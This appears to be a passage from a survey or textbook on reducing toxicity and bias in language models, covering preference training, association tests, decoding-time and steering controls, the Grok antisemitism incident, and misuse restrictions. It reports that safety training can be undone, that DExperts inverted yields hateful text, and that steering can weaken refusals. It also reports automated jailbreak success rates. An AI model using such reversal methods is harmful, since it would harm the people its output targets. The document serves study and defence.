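The opponent in adversarial training can also be a person or program that searches for prompts that draw out bad answers. The developer then trains the model on what the opponent finds. In 2019 Dinan and colleagues had crowd-workers attack a system meant to keep dialogue safe, so they could retrain it on the offensive messages it missed. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, a survey by Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), traces how this approach spread. In 2020 another team asked crowd-workers to provoke chatbots into offensive replies over several turns, using either hostile or innocent messages.

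Earlier turns in a conversation matter because they can make an otherwise harmless reply harmful. "I agree with you" is harmful as an answer to a racist remark, for example, and the survey cites evidence that language models were three times as likely to agree with toxic comments as with neutral ones. By 2022, researchers were also using one language model to write attacks on another, since paying people to write them is expensive.

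Developers of assistants made this search part of post-training. People or programs attack the model, and a person or classifier identifies the bad answers. The developer pairs these with better answers to the same prompts, trains the model to prefer the better ones, and starts the search again. One common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation, which minimises:

−log σ(β log [p(good) ÷ p₀(good)] − β log [p(bad) ÷ p₀(bad)])

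Here p is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied one round of this training to a version of GPT-2. They created 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia, using a classifier to push the model towards toxicity for the bad one in each pair. They tested the model on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text. The average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, a measure of the model's error in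 predicting ordinary text, rose slightly from 21.7 to 23.3.

The reduction is large, but 0.208 is still well above zero. The method can only correct failures that a searcher finds and a judge recognises. A judge can easily recognise an insult but may mistake a politely worded stereotype for a good answer.

### What preference training leaves inside the model

Lee and colleagues wanted to know why the toxic output had decreased. GPT-2 makes each prediction by passing a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains thousands of units called neurons. When the list contains a certain pattern, a neuron responds by adding its own fixed set of numbers to the list, which makes some words more likely.

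To find neurons that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using GPT-2's internal numbers. This gave them a "toxic" direction, and they selected the 128 neurons whose contributions aligned most closely with it. Some promoted swearwords, and others promoted words such as "idiots" and "hypocritical". Subtracting the contribution of one of these neurons from the final layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

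Preference training barely changed the neurons that promote toxic text. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But tiny changes across the earlier layers shifted the input to these neurons just enough to make them respond less. Lee and colleagues concluded that the training had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. They confirmed this by restoring the original level of toxicity with a small change to the trained model.

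In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, dispute part of this explanation. They repeated the training on four models. Then, in the untrained version of each model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-training activity levels and measured how much of the reduction in toxicity this reproduced.

| Model | Toxicity before training | Toxicity after training | Share of the reduction reproduced |
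|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

Reduced activity in toxic neurons therefore explains at most a quarter of the drop in toxicity, and very little of it in two of the newer models. The rest came from small shifts in activity throughout the model. Slightly more than half of all neurons shifted away from the toxic direction and the others shifted towards it, which produced a net reduction. When the researchers applied only the shifts away from the toxic direction, toxicity fell below the trained model's level in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in the other two.

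The later results overturn the idea that a few neurons account for the improvement, but they support the conclusion that the ability survives. The relevant parameters again barely changed. Both teams suggest that this is partly by design, since preference training preserves a model's other skills by discouraging it from departing far from its original behaviour. Their experiments used a narrow set of training pairs on relatively small models, so a commercial assistant's much longer post-training might change the model more. The finding matters for open-weight models whichever neurons are involved, because anyone who can change the parameters can try to undo the training.

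### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

Post-training can also leave stereotypes that appear only in indirect tests. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models that described African Americans favourably when asked about them directly still judged speakers of African-American English more harshly than speakers of standard American English. A model trained not to insult a named group may therefore still be biased against the way its members write.

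In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test to assistants whose internal numbers are secret. The model receives a shuffled list of words, some about offices and some about weddings, and must write "Ben" or "Julia" after each one. The score is:

share of office words given to Ben + share of wedding words given to Julia − 1

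The score ranges from −1 to 1, and an even split scores 0. If Ben gets six of seven office words and Julia gets three of seven wedding words, the score is 6/7 + 3/7 − 1 = 0.29.

The researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4, one of the models, had correctly answered 98% of the BBQ questions that give no clue to the answer. Yet when it had to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 words, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Taken together, the eight models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to show more bias. The reported statistics imply a moderate average standardised effect of about 0.42, though it varied widely between models and topics.

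The test leaves the model little room to be neutral. Someone who has to label "agony" as either black or white might choose based on a figure of speech, without holding any view about people. The names of groups are less prone to this problem, and the models also associated women's names with home and the humanities.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the association test on 15 of these stereotypes with newer models. It compared the models' direct answers with their answers after written reasoning.

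| Model family | Average score, direct answer | Average score, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning cut the score by more than two-thirds for GPT and Claude and made no clear difference for the other models. The Claude result is stronger evidence that reasoning caused the drop, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas for GPT they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

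Apsel and Jones then tried the same test on neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any model family, so it doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. They suggest that it may draw on values about social groups that the model learned in post-training. They also warn that reasoning models may only have become better at this kind of test.

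A model's reasoning can be used to measure bias. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) told five models how to sort words and counted the tokens they generated before answering. One condition paired men's names with career and women's with family, and the other reversed the pairings. The extra tokens correspond to the extra time people take in the Implicit Association Test, on which the method is based.

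OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. The difference was statistically significant in nine of ten tests, with standardised effects between 0.53 and 1.26. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller effects, from 0.12 to 0.72, in eight of the ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on race and gender, using more tokens when the instruction matched the stereotype. It also often identified the exercise, and used the abbreviation "IAT" (Implicit Association Test) in 16% of its reasoning.

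Refusals differed in the same way. About 85% of the pairings o3-mini refused to make went against the stereotype, while 84% of those Claude refused fit it.

The token counts are imperfect evidence of prejudice because part of the effect may come from the difficulty of following an odd instruction. All five models also used more tokens when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The extra reasoning does not itself harm anyone, and Lee and Lai did not test whether it led to worse decisions about people.

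### Stereotypes spread across many stories

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) let models write freely, whereas association tests force a model to choose. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 attributes, such as being Jewish or having a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model wrote a story of about 200 words and had to invent everything else about the character. The 23 models tested wrote about 650,000 stories in ten languages.

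Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes from each story, and the researchers looked for combinations that appeared too often. Their measure, called lift, divides how common an attribute is among characters of one kind by how common it is among all characters:

lift = P(attribute b, given attribute a) ÷ P(attribute b)

If 4% of all characters work in finance but 10% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 2.5, the ratio of the second rate to the first. The researchers kept the 1,580 associations that had a lift of at least 2 and passed a statistical test. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated them on a five-point scale, and an association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4.

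All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 harmless ones. Twelve linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. Larger models did no better, and models that users rated more highly produced slightly more harmful associations. On the bias benchmark BBQ, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7%.

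The harmful associations a model produced also depended on the language of the prompt. About half appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. English prompts led to stories that described Latin American immigrants as less educated, whereas the link between women and administrative jobs appeared in all ten languages. A developer who tests only in English will miss many of the harmful associations that appear in other languages.

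These are distributional stereotypes of the kind Weidinger and colleagues described, and the usual search for failures misses them. A judge that reads one story about a Jewish banker has no reason to reject it, because the problem is how often such stories occur. Correcting the problem would require a judge that compares many answers, or a reward for variety like the one that worked in Wu and colleagues' hiring game.

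Using language models as judges is also difficult because they rate harm differently from people. When Le Jeune and colleagues asked the 23 models to rate the same associations, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the human panel's. The models rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, but they underrated the harm of those about age, religion, income, education and immigration. These gaps were at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but education and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations.

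The counts do not measure how many readers would meet a harmful story, because a rare attribute can have a lift of 2. Some associations reflect real differences, such as a link between poverty and disability. The panel judged whether an association reinforces a harmful stereotype, and an accurate association may also do that. The panel was 90% White and all its members lived in one country, so it probably missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore treat their counts as lower bounds.

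### Whether associations predict decisions

Critics of implicit measures object that an association matters only if it affects what someone does, and psychologists have argued about this for years. *Reproducibility of Implicit Association Test (IAT)* (2023) discusses a review in which physicians' scores for racial bias did not correlate significantly with their medical decisions in eight of nine studies. By contrast, *Detection of Racial Bias from Physiological Responses* (2021) cites an analysis of 122 studies in which the test predicted racial bias better than self-reports did. Both findings can be true, since self-reports may predict very little. Neither transfers directly to language models, because the human test measures reaction times and the version for assistants counts the words they choose.

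Bai and colleagues tried to answer the objection with a second test, in which a model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben and then decides who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The eight models' decisions followed the stereotype more often than chance, again on 19 of 21 topics. The standardised effect was about 0.22, roughly half as large as for word associations.

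In GPT-4, a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But the researchers measured this link by putting both tests in the same prompt. GPT-4 had already paired Ben with office words when it chose who should lead the management workshop, and a language model is likely to stay consistent with what it has just written. The researchers had also matched the decisions to the word lists, which they acknowledge may make the decisions less realistic. The result shows that biased word associations and discriminatory decisions go together under favourable conditions, but not whether a word test can predict what a model will do in an employer's software.

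GPT-4 showed less bias when it was asked about one person at a time. It answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science, and 100% of the time when asked about humanities. An employer could therefore reduce some bias by having a model assess each applicant separately, although making a shortlist would still require comparing them.

Hiring tests also support the critics. Bai and colleagues found some of the strongest negative associations with the word "black", yet the assistants that Wang and colleagues tested chose Black candidates slightly more often than equally qualified White ones. One decision also doesn't reliably predict another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that older models hired women more often than otherwise identical men but mostly offered them lower pay. These experiments used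 different models and different signs of group membership, so they don't prove that associations are irrelevant, but they show that an employer can't rely on an association score to predict which applicants a model will favour.

The objection is weaker against StereoTales, where the stereotype is already in the finished product. If a publisher used one of these models to write a series of children's books, readers would encounter the pattern even though the model had made no decisions about real people.

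## Reducing toxicity while the model is running

Preference training makes toxic output less likely but largely leaves the model able to produce it. Developers can get a similar effect without retraining the model by intervening each time it writes an answer. They can put instructions in the prompt, adjust the probabilities of the next token, or alter the model's internal activity. These three methods reduce toxicity that no user asked for, which is usually treated as a problem with the training data. Guardrails also work while the model is running, but developers rely on them mainly against misuse.

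### Instructions in the prompt

A sentence placed before the user's request affects everything the model writes after it. Developers of assistants therefore put instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives at the start of every conversation, and can change the model's behaviour just by editing that text.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) told a model with about a billion parameters to keep its output "respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content". Its toxicity score fell from 41.4 to 32.1 out of 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, but only from 31.2 to 31.0 on RealToxicityPrompts. The model had only been pretrained and hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so an assistant might respond better to such a prompt.

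*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts, fine-tuning and three kinds of activation steering on four models, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. Prompts and fine-tuning removed less toxicity than any of the steering methods. But when the task was to make a model write about a given subject, such as carrots, prompts did better than steering. Instructions therefore seem to work better for adding something to a model's output than for keeping something out.

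Prompts may also be unreliable against bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found a large gap between how bias remedies perform in the usual tests and how they perform in realistic conditions. It recommends changing a model's internal representations instead of relying on prompts alone.

### Two helper models

DExperts changes the probabilities of the next token with the help of two other language models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one helper on non-toxic online comments and the other on toxic ones. A language model gives every possible next token a score, which can be any number, and then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. DExperts changes the scores before this conversion:

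new score = z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the main model's score for a token, z⁺ is the non-toxic helper's score, z⁻ is the toxic helper's score, and the weight α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose only two words are possible, a slur and a neutral word, and α is 2:

| | Slur | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's score | 1 | 1 |
| Non-toxic helper's score | 0 | 1 |
| Toxic helper's score | 1 | 0 |
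| Correction | 2 × (0 − 1) = −2 | 2 × (1 − 0) = +2 |
| New score | −1 | 3 |
| Probability before | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after | 2% | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the slur would still have a probability of 12%. A word that both helpers score equally gets no correction, so the method doesn't correct much of the vocabulary. It uses two helpers so that the general habits of online commenters largely cancel out. Both learned from comments in the same collection, so the remaining difference between their scores mostly reflects toxicity.

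Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and a weight of 2. They again calculated toxicity probability from 25 continuations per prompt. Perplexity here measures how badly a larger model predicts the output, so a high value is a rough sign of unnatural text.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 25.5 |
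| Further pretraining on non-toxic text | 0.36 | 31.2 |
| Non-toxic helper writing alone | 0.46 | 40.6 |
| DExperts with small helpers | 0.12 | 38.2 |
| DExperts with large helpers | 0.13 | 32.4 |

DExperts reduced toxicity much more than further training on clean text did, and with large helper models it raised perplexity by almost the same amount. But like further training, it depends on data, since the helpers learned from about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments that people had labelled. Far fewer may be enough, because helpers each trained on only about 650 comments reduced toxicity to roughly the level of the strongest rival method.

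Human raters saw a smaller difference when they compared single continuations. They judged the DExperts text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than the reverse. This is understandable because most single continuations of a non-toxic prompt are harmless with or without DExperts. The raters found the two models' text equally fluent.

The method does not require access to the main model's parameters. Liu and colleagues applied it to a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which showed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Toxicity probability fell from 0.52 to 0.11. They also warn that such methods can be used to generate hateful text. Making the weight negative would be enough, since it would favour the words to which the toxic helper gives higher probability.

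### The 2026 replication

Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on GPT-2 Small with the original helpers. They lowered the weight from 2 to 1.5 to make the text more natural, and penalised repeated words. They generated one continuation per prompt and scored it with Perspective. With DExperts, the share of continuations of non-toxic prompts that scored above 0.5 fell from about 4.2% to zero.

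A perfect result and the original paper's toxicity probability of 0.13 may describe similar performance, even though they look inconsistent. If each continuation had a 0.5% chance of being toxic, 99.5% of single continuations would be safe, but about 12% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25.

The researchers then gave the model prompts from ToxiGen, which are meant to elicit implicit hate, and 98.5% of the continuations were rated safe. They interpret the drop from 100% as a sign that the method is brittle against hate without slurs, but the result is weak evidence either way. The continuations could run to 30 tokens instead of 20, which gave the model more chances to write something toxic. More importantly, Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, so the true safety rate could be well below 98.5%. The helpers also learned from overt abuse, which is another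 reason to expect them to miss polite stereotypes.

In the replication, DExperts also increased generation time from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds per continuation. Liu and colleagues had measured a smaller increase, from 0.09 seconds to between 0.19 and 0.33, depending on the size of the helper models. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one, so much of the tenfold increase probably comes from how the replication ran the models. Even a twofold increase is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests, because it adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a developer pays for filtering or preference training once.

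### Changing the model's internal activity

Activation steering avoids running extra models and instead changes the list of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. The developer runs toxic and non-toxic texts through the model, averages the numbers at one layer for each type, and takes the difference as a direction from toxic to non-toxic. While the model writes, the program shifts its numbers in that direction. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the change as:

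h′ = h + α × n × v

Here h is the list of numbers at the chosen layer, v is the direction, scaled to length 1, α is the steering strength, and n is a factor that makes strengths comparable between layers. Suppose the list has only two numbers, which average (4, 1) for toxic texts and (1, 1) for non-toxic ones. The direction is then (−1, 0). If α × n is 2, steering changes (3, 5) to (1, 5). Real lists contain thousands of numbers, and steering usually changes many of them.

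Macocco and colleagues derived their steering from 356 highly toxic and 379 non-toxic entries in RealToxicityPrompts. A large language model judged the results on a three-point scale, and its toxicity ratings matched those of human raters exactly in 172 of 200 cases. Steering removed more toxicity than prompting did, but its effect was weaker on the instruction-tuned versions. This limits its practical value, because people use those versions as assistants.

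Steering can also damage the text. In the experiments on adding a subject, successful steering often made the pretrained models repeat themselves. One steered towards carrots wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Perplexity did not detect this repetition or correlate with the judge's fluency ratings. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can have a low perplexity, while an original sentence can have a high one. The share of different words in a text correlated much better with the ratings, at 0.81. Many studies of toxicity, including the original test of DExperts, use perplexity as their main automatic measure of fluency, so they may have missed some of the damage.

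Other side effects are harder to notice because the text remains fluent. Ong and colleagues steered three open-weight models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness and taking the initiative, and had another model rate every output for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering towards each behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas steering in random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points.

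The similarity between two directions does not predict these side effects. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues found that checking whether a direction points away from the one for refusing harmful requests did not predict its effect on refusals, though developers sometimes rely on this check to decide that a direction is safe to use. A developer who steers a model away from toxicity should therefore test its refusals afterwards, because steering might reduce insults while making misuse easier. The researchers' method, which uses only the unsteered model, correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of the cases it flagged as major.

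Steering only when necessary can do less harm to a model's general performance. *GAPS* (2026) compares constant steering with methods that decide at each token whether to steer, and adds gates that control individual numbers in the list. At the same level of toxicity, the selective methods had lower perplexity than constant steering on both models tested. The new gates also helped Gemma 3 4B keep much more of its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but made little difference for Qwen3 1.7B.

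Results vary between models, and researchers don't fully understand why. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) reports that an internal intervention cut toxicity by 29% in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, but had a negligible effect on GPT-2 Medium. It attributes the difference to the smaller model's limited capacity to represent toxicity. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lee and colleagues substantially lowered GPT-2's toxicity by subtracting a single neuron's contribution.

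### Adding toxic text to make steering easier

Li and colleagues suspected that the training text matters more than size. They reasoned that if preference training only bypasses a model's ability to produce toxic text, giving the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity might help. They therefore added toxic text to the pretraining data instead of filtering it out.

Researchers pretrained models with the Olmo-1B architecture on C4, a filtered web collection, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussions. They kept C4 at about 20 billion tokens and raised 4chan's share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models for each mixture. Keeping the amount of clean text constant meant that no model did worse simply from training on less of it.

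The researchers steered the models using inference-time intervention. Each Olmo-1B model has 384 attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The method tests how well a simple classifier can recognise toxicity from each head's activity, then shifts the activity of selected heads away from toxicity. The researchers steered the top 30 heads at three strengths and used Perspective to score the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets. They also measured the models' prediction loss on ordinary web text.

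| Training text and control | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no control | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no control | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
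| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without any control, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model, as the standard account predicts. When both models were weakly steered, it was less than half as toxic as the clean model on ToxiGen. The comparison is fair because weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models.

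The two models are harder to compare at the stronger settings, which disrupted the 4chan model more. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, almost doubling its perplexity from about 14 to 25, while the clean model's perplexity rose only from about 13 to 18. Comparing settings with similar losses gives a better idea of the benefit. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model scored 8.2 on ToxiGen, while the clean model scored 19.8 at a slightly higher loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model scored 14.3 and the clean model 13.3, so the 4chan model no longer had an advantage.

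Under steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose to 10%. Above that share, toxicity rose again but remained below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues say that other developers would have to find the best share by experiment.

Their explanation is that a model has to represent more features of text than it has numbers to store them in. Features therefore share numbers, and their directions overlap. A feature that rarely occurs in the training text may overlap heavily with others, so pushing against it also disturbs them. They define the entanglement of a feature i as its greatest overlap with any other feature j:

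Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j other than i

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the result is 0 when a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as another. The researchers first studied this in a tiny model that had to represent 12 features with only four numbers. Even the best arrangement leaves an entanglement of 0.43. When they gave the model more examples of underrepresented features, the entanglement of those features fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

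The larger models showed a similar pattern. Simple classifiers recognised toxicity slightly more accurately from the activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan text than from that of the clean model. The average gain was about one percentage point, but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering acts on the best heads. Toxicity was therefore easier to separate from other features, which is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. 4chan posts also differ from C4 in slang, subject and style, and any of these could affect how well steering works.

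The benefit extended to one kind of preference training, direct preference optimisation, after which the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the 10% model 27.5. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates chosen answers, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6. The researchers also ran an automated attack that searches for wording that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests to the clean model and 38.5% of those to the 10% model, a gap that chance could explain. Steering alone had a larger effect, reducing the clean model's rate from 80% to 46%, so a control aimed at toxicity also hindered misuse.

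Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle in general whether developers should filter toxic text, although they call it a definitive answer. Their models were tiny by current standards and were trained on little text, and even the clean model had a high toxicity score. All the toxicity scores came from Perspective, so some of the apparent improvement could be a change from overt insults to stereotypes that the classifier misses. Ruling this out would require human ratings.

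The plan is also a poor fit for open-weight models, because anyone can run the model without the steering, and it is then more toxic than a model trained only on clean text.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Instructions given to a model while it is running can also make it more toxic. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes unprovoked, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

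xAI apologised and published an explanation on Grok's X account, which Engadget quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update had mistakenly added a set of outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. They remained active for 16 hours. The company ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible, and identified three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to answer like a human and be engaging.

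None of these lines is an instruction to produce hate speech, and a toxicity filter would have no reason to flag them. Matching a user's tone is harmless in a conversation about football, but in a thread of Nazi posts it means writing similar posts. xAI found that the instructions had led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. The company removed the instructions and promised to publish the new system prompt.

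In the same statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". xAI's experiments support only the narrower claim that these instructions triggered the posts. The model still had to be capable of praising Hitler, and its training had not made it refuse when the instructions encouraged it to match a user's tone. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed.

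Other changes make it harder for outsiders to establish the cause. Czopek reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025) that changing a system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. A company can therefore correct or introduce a fault within hours.

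Before xAI gave its explanation, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suspected that the next model, Grok 4, had been released early. In Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Ringer said that a proper fix would probably require retraining, and called output filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids".

Grok 4 soon had a related problem. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as the answer, according to an xAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Filtering the pretraining text could not have prevented this, because the model found the meme while it was running. Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. xAI changed the system prompt to address both problems. For the second, however, it also wrote in the prompt that "a fix to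 the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025).

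## Why misuse is a different problem, and how use is restricted

The controls described so far mostly protect people who don't want hateful or unfair output, whereas in misuse the user wants the harmful output. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) do not count accidents or incompetence as misuse. They acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as harmful, so they keep to fairly clear cases such as fraud and chemical weapons.

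People usually argue for restricting the finished model on three grounds, each partly right: malicious users keep trying, honest users need much of the same knowledge, and a developer can find out who is asking and why only when someone uses the model.

### A user who keeps trying

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests of a certain kind. If the problem is unprompted insults, halving that rate halves the number of insults people read. But a user who wants the harmful answer can simply ask again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises as it did for toxic continuations:

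| Attempts | Chance of success at 1% per attempt | Chance of success at 0.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% |

Such figures exaggerate the risk to an ordinary reader, but a malicious user can keep the one answer that worked and discard the rest.

A model's worst-case output matters most when a single answer could do great damage, such as instructions for a weapon. A fraudster needs a steady supply of messages, so the model's average output matters again, and so does its price. According to Anderljung and Hazell, an OpenAI model could write 750 words for $0.002 in 2023. At that price, $1,000 would have bought half a million messages of that length, and a control that refused half of all requests would at most have doubled the bill.

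Many people who ask for harmful output give up quickly. Ji and colleagues note that whether a control works often depends on how determined the user is. Determined users sometimes get past the controls described below, so developers usually combine several.

A company that runs a model can also notice when a user repeatedly tries to misuse it, and close the account. Changes to the training data cannot do this, because a model trained to refuse has no record of the user's earlier conversations unless someone supplies it.

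### Knowledge that honest users need

Medical research often requires dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In Anderljung and Hazell's example, someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a network might be a criminal or a person responsible for protecting it.

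Sometimes avoiding harm and causing it require the same knowledge. In 2021, two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules and normally penalises predicted toxicity, and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it generated more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Removing the program's ability to predict toxicity would have prevented this, but it would also have made the program worse at designing safe medicines.

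Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that developers should let people use a model without giving them the means to copy or change it. A developer who doesn't want a model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from its training data. Or the developer could keep the text and deny access to anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis, so other users still benefit from its medical knowledge.

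Shevlane contrasts this with withholding part of the software. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT was often offensive, so they published the model without the code needed to produce text from it. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it, including its offensive replies.

Training text does not show who will ask for the information in it or why, and a request shows little more. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A classifier that reads a question about a virus may have little more evidence of its purpose than a filter that reads a web page about the virus. At use time, though, the developer can ask for more evidence, such as the user's identity, employer and past requests. This is a better reason for access checks and monitoring than for classifiers.

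Some harmful capabilities have almost no legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an application that altered photographs to make clothed people appear nude. They would prefer that such a capability did not exist, and a developer loses little by keeping it out of a model.

### Why a guardrail misses hiring bias

Restrictions designed for misuse are poorly suited to biased decisions. Suppose an auditor runs a matched-pair hiring test on a model, using 1,000 CVs, each under a White-sounding and a Black-sounding name, and gets these invented results:

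| Decision on the two versions of a CV | Number of CVs |
|---|---|
| Both invited | 400 |
| Neither invited | 440 |
| Only the version with the White-sounding name invited | 100 |
| Only the version with the Black-sounding name invited | 60 |

The model selects 500 applicants with White-sounding names and 460 with Black-sounding names, a gap of four percentage points. Of the 160 CVs that received different decisions depending on the name, 100 were selected only with the White-sounding name and 60 only with the Black-sounding name. If names made no difference, the split should be about even, and chance would produce one at least this uneven only about 0.2% of the time, so the auditor has good evidence of bias.

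A guardrail checks each of the 2,000 answers separately. None of them needs to contain an insult or mention race, and any single rejection looks reasonable, since the model rejected 440 CVs under both names. Real applicants send only one version of their CV, so a guardrail would have no second version to compare. Even if it saw both versions of one CV, it could not distinguish bias from chance, because the model favoured the Black-sounding name 60 times. With 100 CVs and the same proportions, the model would favour the Black-sounding name 6 times and the other name 10 times, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 45% of the time.

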